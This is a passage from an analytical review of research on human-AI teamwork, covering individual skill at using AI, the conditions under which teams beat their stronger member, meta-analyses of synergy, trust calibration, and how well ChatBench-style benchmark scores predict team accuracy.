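Riedl and Weidmann attribute the differences in κ to theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or needs. With a chatbot, this means noticing what it has not been told and adapting the message accordingly.

They looked for signs of this ability in people's messages to the AI. In examples from Northeastern University, some participants wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question, while others told the AI that they were bad at math and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

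People who showed more perspective-taking did better when working with AI but not when working alone. If perspective-taking were just a sign of general intelligence or effort, it should have predicted performance in both cases. Riedl and Rosas add that people with no perspective-taking got no benefit from AI. The estimate for such people is close to zero (−0.07), but its interval, from −0.84 to 0.70, is also compatible with a considerable benefit or loss.

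The same person's perspective-taking also varied, and the AI's replies were better when they did more of it. Riedl's explanation is that a more considerate prompt produces a better reply, which helps the person reach a better answer. Comparing people with themselves rules out fixed differences between people, such as education, as the cause. It doesn't rule out differences between questions, since people may write clearer messages about questions they half understand, and those questions may also be easier for the AI. An experiment could settle this by teaching perspective-taking to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

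Measuring perspective-taking from the chats also makes it hard to separate from prompt quality. A message that leaves out the question is a sign of poor perspective-taking, but it would lead to a useless reply whatever the reason for the omission. A separate test of social skill, taken before anyone talks to an AI, would be better evidence.

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, which Weidmann wrote with Yixian Xu and David Deming, provides such a test. Before the 249 leaders solved group puzzles, they took tests of emotional perceptiveness, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and skill at a solo version of the puzzle. Emotional perceptiveness correlated .37 with the results of the AI teams they led. The correlation fell to .24 after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, and to .16 after they controlled for solo puzzle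 skill. Social skill measured separately therefore still predicts success with AI, but a correlation of .16 accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

Skill at the solo puzzle was the strongest predictor. This is more evidence that solo ability and ability with AI overlap, although the researchers designed the solo puzzle to measure the skills that the group puzzle requires.

Leaders' scores with AI agents also correlated strongly with their scores with people (.67, or .81 after correcting for measurement error). The corrected correlation was still .69 after the researchers controlled for skills such as solo puzzle-solving and typing speed. Riedl draws a similar conclusion from his own results: "There's no special AI skill." If he is right, skill at working with AI is separate from skill at working alone but not from skill at working with other people.

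The leadership experiment was set up in a way that made that view more likely to hold, though, because its AI agents played the part of human teammates, each with a few clues that the leader had to ask for. An assistant that drafts a report or writes code is less like a human teammate. Even in this experiment, leaders who expressed more positive emotion got better results from people but not from AI agents.

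### Does the second ability carry over?

Riedl and Weidmann's results come from short chats about test questions in a few subjects. If skill at working with AI is general, people who have it should also do well on other kinds of work, with other models, and at other times.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that a single AI partner is not enough to separate general skill at working with AI from a good match with that partner. The study's two models are also very few for estimating what the AI contributes. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warns that item response theory can distort conclusions about AI when the set of models is small.

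Both models also date from 2024. Current models answer most questions of this kind correctly, so κ might now mainly reflect how willing people are to accept the answers.

*Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* provides the best evidence that the ability is general. It defines AIQ as a person's ability to use AI for a wide variety of tasks, and it reports five studies:

- The first two followed players who competed with the help of AI, in 18 years of chess tournaments and in three rounds of the board game renju. Some players did consistently better than others, even after the researchers accounted for the player's own skill and the strength of the AI.
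- In the third, people did a variety of tasks with ChatGPT, and a general factor emerged from their scores.
- The last two repeated this with more people. The factor predicted how well they did on a new task with ChatGPT the same day, and on other new tasks with a different AI later.

The literature seemed to lack a test for a general factor in human-AI teams, and the third study comes close to being one. Every participant used ChatGPT, but later results with Gemini and a renju program suggest the factor is not tied to one model.

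Across the five studies, the researchers variously controlled for IQ, social intelligence, and knowledge of AI or computers, and AIQ still improved the predictions. This is hard to reconcile with Riedl's view that skill with AI is just ordinary social skill, unless the tests of social intelligence missed part of that skill. IQ is also a less direct control than a person's solo score on the same tasks. Someone who writes well will probably write well with ChatGPT, and an IQ test may not fully measure writing ability.

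Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, tested people with newer AI agents on more realistic work. They recruited 93 workers through Upwork for tasks that matched their occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks. Before each of the 386 sessions, chance decided which of five agents the worker would use. An automated grader then scored the result from 0 to 100, and the researchers modeled that score as a sum:

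*y* = agent's skill + person's skill + noise

After every session, the system updates its estimates of the person's skill and the agent's, much as video games rank players who change teams. Suppose it predicts a score of 70 and the team gets 78. If the uncertainty, measured as variance, is 25 for the agent's skill and 75 for the person's, and the noise variance is 100, the system divides the 8 extra points in those proportions. The agent's rating rises by 1, the person's rises by 3, and the remaining 4 points are attributed to luck. Because the same people worked with different agents, the system can gradually separate a person's skill from an agent's.

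Practical experience with language models weakly predicted a person's rating (rank correlation .30, *p* = .041), but attitudes toward AI mostly did not. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the "person's skill" includes professional ability as well as skill at using AI. An accountant who is excellent at spreadsheets would get a high rating even if the agent hardly helped. The equation also assumes that a person is equally good with every agent, which a test of generality should check, among other things.

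How much a user's skill matters probably also depends on the task. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports experiments in which 3,750 people wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. When the task had a clear goal and fixed criteria, about half the gain from a better model came from how people changed their prompts. In an open-ended creative task, most of the gain came from the model itself. The ability that Riedl and Weidmann measured with right-or-wrong questions may therefore matter less for creative work.

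A brief search up to late 2026 found no independent replication of Riedl and Weidmann's two-ability model, and no study that measured κ in the same people on two occasions. A full test would use a crossed design with several current models, add solo scores, and repeat the procedure some weeks later. The AIQ studies cover parts of this, including prediction of performance over time and with another AI. But they don't show how much of the factor in the mixed set of ChatGPT tasks would remain after accounting for what each person could do without AI.

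## When does a human-AI team beat the better of its members?

A team can beat its stronger member only on cases that the stronger member gets wrong and the weaker one gets right. The number of such cases depends on the error correlation, the degree to which the person and the model fail on the same cases. Whether the team benefits from them depends on how well it chooses between conflicting answers.

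### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the questions divide into four groups:

- both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%
- only the person right: 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%
- only the AI right: 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%
- both wrong: 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

At least one of them is right on 94% of the questions, so a team that only chooses between their answers can score at most 94%. They disagree on 14 + 24 = 38% of the questions. If the team picks the right answer in a share *q* of those disagreements, it scores 56 + 38*q*, so it needs *q* above 24/38, or about 63%, to beat the AI's 80%.

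The team would also achieve that 63% by siding with the AI every time, so doing better than a coin toss is not enough to beat the AI. A team that picked the right side in 60% of disagreements would score 78.8%, well above the person's score but below the AI's.

Now suppose the errors are correlated. If *e*ₕ and *e*ₐ are the error rates of the person and the AI, and ρ is the error correlation, then:

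*P*(both wrong) = *e*ₕ*e*ₐ + ρ√[*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)*e*ₐ(1 − *e*ₐ)]

With a correlation of .5, both are wrong on 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 15.2% of the questions, so the ceiling falls to 84.8%. The AI is wrong on 20% of the questions, so only the person is right on 20 − 15.2 = 4.8%. The person is wrong on 30%, so only the AI is right on 30 − 15.2 = 14.8%. To beat the AI, the team now has to pick the right side in more than 14.8/(14.8 + 4.8), or about 75%, of disagreements.

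| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Ceiling | Right side needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 14.0% | 24.0% | 94.0% | 63% |
| .25 | 10.6% | 9.4% | 19.4% | 89.4% | 67% |
| .5 | 15.2% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 84.8% | 75% |
| .75 | 19.7% | 0.3% | 10.3% | 80.3% | 98% |

When the correlation between their errors reaches about .76, the person is wrong whenever the AI is, so a team that only chooses between their two answers cannot achieve synergy. A large gap in ability also makes synergy harder. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the team would need to choose the right answer in more than 89% of disagreements to beat the AI.

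### Counting corrections

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this reasoning into a general theorem. For each yes-or-no case, they record whether the person's first judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision were right. They also assume that the team never overrules an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Two differences then determine the result:

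- Team score − AI-alone score = cases where the team rightly kept the person's answer − cases where it wrongly did so
- Team score − human-alone score = cases where the team rightly took the AI's answer − cases where it wrongly did so

Synergy exists exactly when both differences are positive. If the AI is the stronger partner, only the top difference needs checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person. The theorem doesn't depend on other common assumptions discussed in the paper, such as independent errors and better-than-chance accuracy. A more general version covers teams that sometimes overrule an answer both members gave. For synergy, these teams must gain more from settling disagreements than they lose, on net, from overruling shared answers.

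The theorem essentially tallies decisions the team has already made, so it can't predict synergy in advance. It is more useful for finding out why a team succeeded or failed.

People can rely on an AI appropriately, by one definition, without achieving synergy. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if people do each more often than not when their own first judgment differs from the AI's. The team that picked the right side 60% of the time could meet this standard and still score below the AI.

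The paper applies the theorem to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The last three columns below follow from the published counts:

| Data set | Human-alone | AI-alone | Team | Error correlation | Right side needed | Right side chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | .04 | 56% | 49% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | .35 | 68% | 55% |
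| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | .16 | 68% | 52% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | .37 | 57% | 56% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | .01 | 52% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | .13 | 55% | 58% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | .36 | 58% | 69% |

Synergy appeared in the last three, where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. A low error correlation wasn't enough to produce it. The knee MRI readers and their AI made almost unrelated errors, but when they disagreed, the readers chose the correct answer only about half the time. The colorectal team had a much higher error correlation and still achieved synergy because it settled disagreements well. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, is also the least certain because it comes from only 288 decisions, 97 of which began with a disagreement.

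In the four data sets where the team failed, clinicians lost more by ignoring good AI advice than by following bad advice. Clinicians who were right kept their answer against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time, but those who were wrong switched to a correct AI's answer only 16% to 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI leads people to stop correcting it, but their counts suggest nearly the opposite.

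### When can any rule produce synergy?

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ask whether a computer could achieve synergy if it saw only the two partners' answers and confidence levels. They assume that each partner receives a noisy signal about the truth, that the signals follow bell curves of equal width, and that a partner's confidence reflects the strength of its signal.

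Under these assumptions, they derive a threshold for the error correlation, ρ*. Some rule for combining the partners' answers can beat the better partner if and only if the correlation is below ρ*. As the correlation rises, a growing share of the remaining disagreements are cases where both partners have weak evidence. In those cases, their confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

For two equally accurate partners who do little better than chance, the threshold correlation ρ* is approximately equal to their accuracy. This approximation can't be used for the 70% and 80% example, where the paper's formula gives an impossible correlation of 1.53. The paper is also inconsistent about more accurate partners. It uses the approximation to give a threshold of .8 for two partners who are right 80% of the time, but concludes that nearly perfect partners need a correlation close to zero. According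 to its impossibility theorem, every rule does worse than the better partner once the correlation exceeds the threshold, but a rule that always follows the better partner would do equally well. The general idea of a threshold is therefore more convincing than any particular value.

Guo and colleagues tested the theory on data from people and image classifiers that sorted pictures into 16 categories. The theory predicts a lower threshold when there are more categories, and for 16 it is about .19. In 2,153 human-AI pairs below the threshold, combining the two partners' answers improved on the better partner by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In 1,847 pairs above it, the average gain was 0.3 points, not distinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when the partners differed more in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

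In this test, a formula combined the answers afterwards, so no person had to decide whether to believe the AI. Such formulas have achieved synergy elsewhere too. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, describes a method that weights each judgment by confidence and can beat both partners even where the AI is already better than people. In medicine, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from Science of Intelligence, reports that combining doctors' diagnoses with those of AI models gave the most accurate results, because the two make different mistakes. These results show that useful information is often available, but they don't show that a person who sees the AI's answer will use it.

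A formula also needs confidence ratings that remain informative when the partners disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 human experts played with 16 AI agents. The teams beat both the people and the AI working alone. But when an expert and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for telling who was right. The experts must have used something else to choose, such as their own knowledge or the content of the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues' limits don't cover teams that use such information, or discussions that produce an answer neither partner started with.

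### The average result

The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone show how often people realize this potential in practice. AI agents carried out the October 2026 analysis, from the search for papers to the extraction of results. It pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues report almost no overlap with the studies in their 2024 analysis. Effects are in Hedges' *g*, with 95% confidence intervals where the 2026 paper gives them:

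| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly non-generative | Generative |
| Effects for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

New studies with a different kind of AI again found that human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone, which makes both findings more credible.

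The larger shortfall in 2026 is weak evidence that synergy has become harder to achieve. The 2024 figure lies within the new interval, and 8 of the 54 experiments behind the new estimate were outliers. Without them, the shortfall was 0.20, slightly smaller than in 2024. A small part of any shortfall may come from the baseline bias described earlier, because the better of two measured scores tends to be too high.

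The averages are a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. For both augmentation and synergy, more than 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. An average shortfall of 0.35 is therefore compatible with many teams achieving synergy and others doing far worse than the AI alone.

The synergy estimate also rests on only the 54 of 451 experiments that tested the AI alone, and these may be unusual. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when it can plausibly complete the task without help, and people have least to add on those tasks. If so, the average for all the experiments would be better than −0.35. The augmentation estimate has a different weakness, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a second statistical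 check found no sign of missing studies.

Another limitation is that the analysis lags behind new research. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which excludes preprints and, with them, many experiments with the newest models. Peer review can take a year or more, so an analysis from October 2026 mostly describes people working with older AI. Newer models could make synergy rarer by raising the AI-alone score, or more common by explaining their answers better and indicating their uncertainty more clearly.

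The checks on the AI agents were limited too. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test. They also had a model from another developer audit random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. It disagreed about full papers where it couldn't get the text. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose results it checked, but even if 5% of all the papers contained an error, a random sample of 30 would have about a one-in-five chance of missing them all. There were 1,955 effects, too many for anyone to have checked all of them by hand.

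### Relative ability, division of labor and explanations

The strongest predictor of augmentation in the 2026 analysis was which partner did better alone. People gained much more when the AI was stronger than they were. The 2024 analysis found the reverse for synergy. Teams beat both partners when the person was stronger and fell short when the AI was stronger.

The worked example helps explain this if the scores are swapped, so that the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%. The team still needs to pick the right side in more than 63% of disagreements, but the person can now reach 63% by keeping their own answer every time. Any well-judged switch to the AI's answer then produces synergy. When the AI is stronger, a person who usually keeps their own answer starts well below the AI's score. This fits the seven data sets, in which most clinicians were reluctant to switch and synergy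 appeared only where they were at least as good as the AI.

Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that in the 2024 analysis, teams did best on creative tasks, while AI alone did better than teams on decisions. Part of that difference may come from the relative ability of people and AI instead of anything special about creative work. In the 2026 analysis, the AI had a clear lead over people on decision tasks, while the two were more evenly matched on creative tasks.

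Both augmentation and synergy were higher in the 2026 analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work can help when their strengths differ. Suppose a task has two equal parts, and the person scores 90% on the first and 60% on the second, while the AI does the reverse. Each scores 75% on the whole task alone, but the team scores 90% if each does the part it is better at. The team has no disagreements to settle, but someone has to know in advance who is better at each part.

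The AI's confidence can sometimes provide that knowledge. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) used an online fact-checking experiment to look for the best way to divide cases between people and an AI. They report that the best policy automates the cases where the AI is confident. People in the experiment also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, and automating those cases avoids this problem. But the policy works only if the AI is usually right when it is confident.

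Augmentation was higher in the 2026 analysis when the AI explained its answer, but explanations did not produce synergy in the 2024 analysis. Both findings could be true, since an explanation might persuade people to accept more of a strong AI's answers without helping them notice its mistakes.

None of these comparisons establishes a cause. Experiments that divided labor may have differed from the others in their tasks, people or models, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately. They also tested many characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, so the result for division of labor and synergy (*p* = .031) could easily be due to chance. The result for relative ability and augmentation (*p* = .007) is somewhat stronger.

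### Can people learn when to trust an AI?

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, Julian Berger and colleagues found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback. Several of them are at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, whose announcement, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, describes the original verdict on human-AI teams as "overly pessimistic".

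Berger and colleagues compared the experiments that told people the right answers with those that did not:

| Conditions | Effects | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows cover the experiments in which the AI explained its answers. In these, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (interval 0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether it led to a right answer. Someone might learn, for example, that the AI's reasons are sound for one kind of image and unreliable for another.

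This is plausible but far from established. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and the 24 effects for explanations with feedback came from four of those 10. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with no synergy. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so easier tasks or better-matched partners in the studies with feedback might explain the result. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study characteristics one at a time.

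They also found more direct evidence in three studies that published trial-by-trial results. Over time, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the experiment gave them useful information about its performance. Averaging all the trials hides this improvement, so the original meta-analysis may have underestimated what experienced users can achieve.

The reanalysis weakens the conclusion that people are inherently poor at working with AI. It doesn't change the finding that teams in the experiments usually did worse than their better member. It also covers the same systems as the 2024 analysis, which were mostly non-generative. Feedback at work is often late or missing, too. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumor, and a manager never finds out how a rejected job applicant would have performed.

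### When a second opinion repeats the first

If a doctor and an AI both identify a fracture from the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little evidence, but it may still make the doctor feel more certain. Economists call the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect". *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this mistake affects human-AI teams.

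The model treats evidence as a collection of separate cues, each of which points toward yes or no with some noise. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each partner combines its cues into one number, ℓ, which is positive if they favor yes and negative if they favor no, and further from zero when the evidence is stronger. A person who ignores the overlap then decides by the sign of:

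ℓₕ + βℓₐ

Here β is the person's trust in the AI, and a value of 1 means the person takes the AI's evidence at face value. Any cue available to both partners enters the sum through both terms, so the person counts it more than once.

A person who corrected for the overlap and trusted the AI fully would always do at least as well as either partner alone. For someone who ignores the overlap, Kong and colleagues find three possible outcomes:

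- The AI makes the person less accurate if the overlap is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI is weak.
- The team beats both partners if the AI has enough new information to outweigh the double counting.
- The AI alone is best once it is strong enough, provided there is some overlap.

When a person fully trusts the AI, double counting becomes a danger if they already know more than half of the AI's evidence. With a trust of 0.5, the threshold is three-quarters. Some distrust can therefore protect people from double counting, but it also makes them use a strong AI less.

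The harm from double counting is small in this model unless people trust the AI too much. By the paper's formula, a person who takes the AI's evidence at face value can lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. In one of the worst cases, a person who is right 76% of the time works with an AI that has a third of the person's cues and no others, and the person's accuracy falls to just under 75%. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a reprint of MIT's press release, describes teams that do worse than either partner would alone. This can't happen in the model for people who ignore the overlap, because an AI weak enough to lower the person's accuracy is always too weak to beat the team on its own.

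Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from ChatBench, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 people who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

| AI model | Team | AI-alone | Synergy | Estimated overlap |
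|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% | −3.3 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 78.7% | +0.8 | 13% |

The difference for Llama was not statistically significant. Kong and colleagues kept only cases where the AI recommended a definite answer, which may help explain why Llama did so much better here than the 39% in the data Riedl and Weidmann analyzed.

These data show little sign of harmful double counting. People gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 times the ideal weight under the model. At that weight, double counting could make people less accurate only if the overlap were above about 86%, and the estimated overlaps were 7% and 13%. People did not ignore the overlap completely, but the data could not show how well they accounted for it. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that people underused the AI than that they treated overlapping evidence as independent.

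Even the underuse may be partly an artifact of the method. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by running the model up to 50 times on each question and recording how often it was right. Participants saw only one response, so they couldn't have known this number. Some of their apparent distrust may be uncertainty about how reliable the AI was on a particular question.

Kong and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much teams might have gained by using this information better. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they took its answer 70% of the time. The simulation replaced those decisions with a rule that chose the answer more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule took GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and raised team accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the weaker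 model, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants had. Unlike the rule, the participants could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning.

### Too little trust and too much

Other experiments also find that people give AI too little weight. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and, to a lesser extent, because they underestimated the AI's. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the expert players missed a correct suggestion from the AI in 3.7% of cases and followed a misleading one in 1.5%.

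People can also trust an AI far too much, especially when they have no answer of their own. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to AI almost never did, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident.

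These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The ChatBench participants had chosen an answer before they saw the AI's, while those in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues faced questions that many of them would otherwise have left blank. People may be reluctant to change an answer they already have but accept almost any answer when they have none. The experiments also differ in other ways, and tests with deliberately wrong advice don't measure how often AI would mislead people in normal use.

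Telling people in general to trust AI less, or to trust it more, would therefore help in some situations and hurt in others. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones worked better. Participants then asked for and followed the AI's bad advice less often, and they answered more accurately. They were also more willing to admit that they didn't know, though still much less willing than people without AI.

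## Do model benchmarks predict how people perform with a model?

Anyone who picks an AI model by its benchmark score assumes that people will do better with a higher-scoring model. Testing this assumption requires benchmark scores and human-AI team scores on the same questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides both for questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark on which OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported their models' scores.

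### Turning a benchmark into conversations

The 396 questions covered mathematics at three levels (228 questions), conceptual physics (84) and moral judgments (84). In the main experiment, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They earned $5 plus 10 cents for every right answer. They were randomly assigned to a group that could go straight to the chatbot ("direct-to-AI") or one that had to answer each question alone first ("answer-first"). The dataset, which includes two pilot studies, contains 7,336 conversations.

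People had to send the chatbot at least one message but could write whatever they liked. The software stopped them from copying and pasting the question because Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on a screen. That is reasonable for many everyday uses, but a student with a worksheet would paste the question in.

### Letter-only and free-text scores

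A benchmark score also depends on the required answer format. In letter-only scoring, which many public leaderboards use, the model must reply with just A, B, C or D. This makes grading easy, but the model can't write out its reasoning first. In free-text scoring, the model gets only the question and the options and can answer in any format, and a second model then extracts the final choice. The response is close to what a user would see after pasting in the question.

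Chang and colleagues ran each model 50 times on every question with each method. The letter-only scores below come from the version that shows the model five solved examples first. The rows for all questions weight each subject by its number of questions.

| Model and subject | People alone | AI alone, letter-only | AI alone, free-text | Team, direct-to-AI | Team, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
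| **GPT-4o** | | | | | |
| Elementary math | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| High school math | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| College math | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| Physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Moral judgments | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| All questions | 58% | 71% | 87% | 78% | 78% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| Elementary math | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| High school math | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
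| College math | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Physics | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Moral judgments | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% | 74% |
| All questions | 61% | 39% | 64% | 69% | 73% |

(The people-alone scores differ between the models because different people worked with each one.)

On average, the letter-only score differed from the team score by 21 percentage points, and the free-text score differed by 10. The whole improvement came from Llama, the weaker model, for which the average difference fell from 30 points to 8. For GPT-4o, it was about 12 points with either method. Its letter-only score was too low for mathematics, where it benefits from writing out its working, and its free-text score was too high because people working with it did not get all the answers it could have given them.

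The scoring method also determines whether people with GPT-4o show synergy. They scored 78%, which is 7 points above GPT-4o's letter-only score and 9 points below its free-text score. Augmentation is 20 points with either method.

People with Llama had positive synergy by either measure, and it was 5 to 9 points with free-text scoring. Much of this synergy came from the moral questions, on which people were far better than Llama. People scored slightly higher on those questions without Llama's help than with it, although the difference could be due to chance. Leaving the moral questions to people and everything else to Llama would have produced a score of about 70%, roughly the same as the direct-to-AI teams.

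The gap between the two models was much smaller when people used them. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's free-text score was about 25 points higher than Llama's. With people, its lead was 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. A company that could run a small model cheaply on its own machines might accept a loss of 5 points but not one of 25.

### Did people with Llama beat GPT-4o?

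The blog post *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025) reports that people with Llama scored 78%, while GPT-4o alone scored 71%, so people with a weak model beat a strong model working alone. The post attributes these figures to Riedl and Weidmann's research on separate abilities for working alone and with AI. The company that published the post sells a tool for measuring how well staff work with AI.

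The 71% is a letter-only score. It matches GPT-4o's letter-only average in ChatBench, and the 39% that the post gives for Llama matches too, so the data appear to be the same. Here is the comparison with both baselines:

| | Score | Lead over GPT-4o, letter-only (71%) | Lead over GPT-4o, free-text (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Llama, direct-to-AI | 69% | −2 | −18 |
| People with Llama, answer-first | 73% | +2 | −14 |
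| People with Llama, as the blog post reports | 78% | +7 | −9 |

The claim does not hold when GPT-4o's free-text answers are scored. Even with the letter-only baseline, the unadjusted scores are nearly tied. The blog post's 78% is probably an estimate from Riedl and Weidmann's statistical model, which adjusts for people's ability and question difficulty. Adding their 23-point gain to the 56% that people scored alone gives 79%, close to the blog post's figure. People with Llama matched GPT-4o's free-text score only on the moral questions, and people with no AI did at least as well on those.

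In their own summary of the research, Riedl and Weidmann make the more modest claim that people did significantly better with Llama than alone. ChatBench supports this, although the unadjusted gain is 8 to 12 points rather than 23. The improvement is also less surprising than it first seemed. Llama's 39% score made it look much worse than the people it was helping, but it did about as well as they did when it could write out its reasoning.

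### Predicting individual questions

A benchmark that mispredicts people's average accuracy with a model might still predict which questions they will get right. Chang and colleagues found that the model's free-text accuracy on each question correlated with the team's accuracy on it at .45 in the direct-to-AI condition and .46 in the answer-first condition. The model's accuracy therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in team accuracy across questions.

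Some of this shortfall is noise, because few people answered each question. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated teams that were exactly as accurate as the model on every question, with the same number of answers as in the real data. The simulated correlations were between .88 and .94.

That range probably makes the shortfall look larger than it is. When a model always gets a question right, its simulated teams do too, so their accuracy has no noise. Real teams were often right only some of the time, and there were fewer than five conversations per question for each model and condition. With five answers and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 20 points. If half the variation in the measured team accuracies were noise, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about .71, and the observed .45 would correspond to a true correlation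 of about .64. That would still be well below the correlation of 1 expected if a benchmark and a team test measured the same thing.

The model's accuracy correlated even more weakly with how much people improved on a question (.26 and .27). Combining the model's accuracy with people's accuracy without AI predicted team accuracy better, with correlations of .63 in the direct-to-AI condition and .55 in the answer-first condition, or 40% and 30% of the variation. An inexpensive test of people without AI therefore improves the prediction considerably here, but most of the variation remains unexplained, partly because of noise.

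### What happened in the conversations

Chang and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% mirrored the benchmark, meaning that the person restated the question almost exactly, the chatbot answered it, and the person submitted that answer.

The chatbots helped more often than they hurt. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and abandoned 10% of their right ones. Most of the corrections probably came straight from the chatbot. In the pilot data, 63 of the 66 corrected answers matched the chatbot's.

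To see how people lost accuracy, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times by itself but that someone got wrong while using it. This happened in just over 300 conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama:

| What the chatbot gave the person | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

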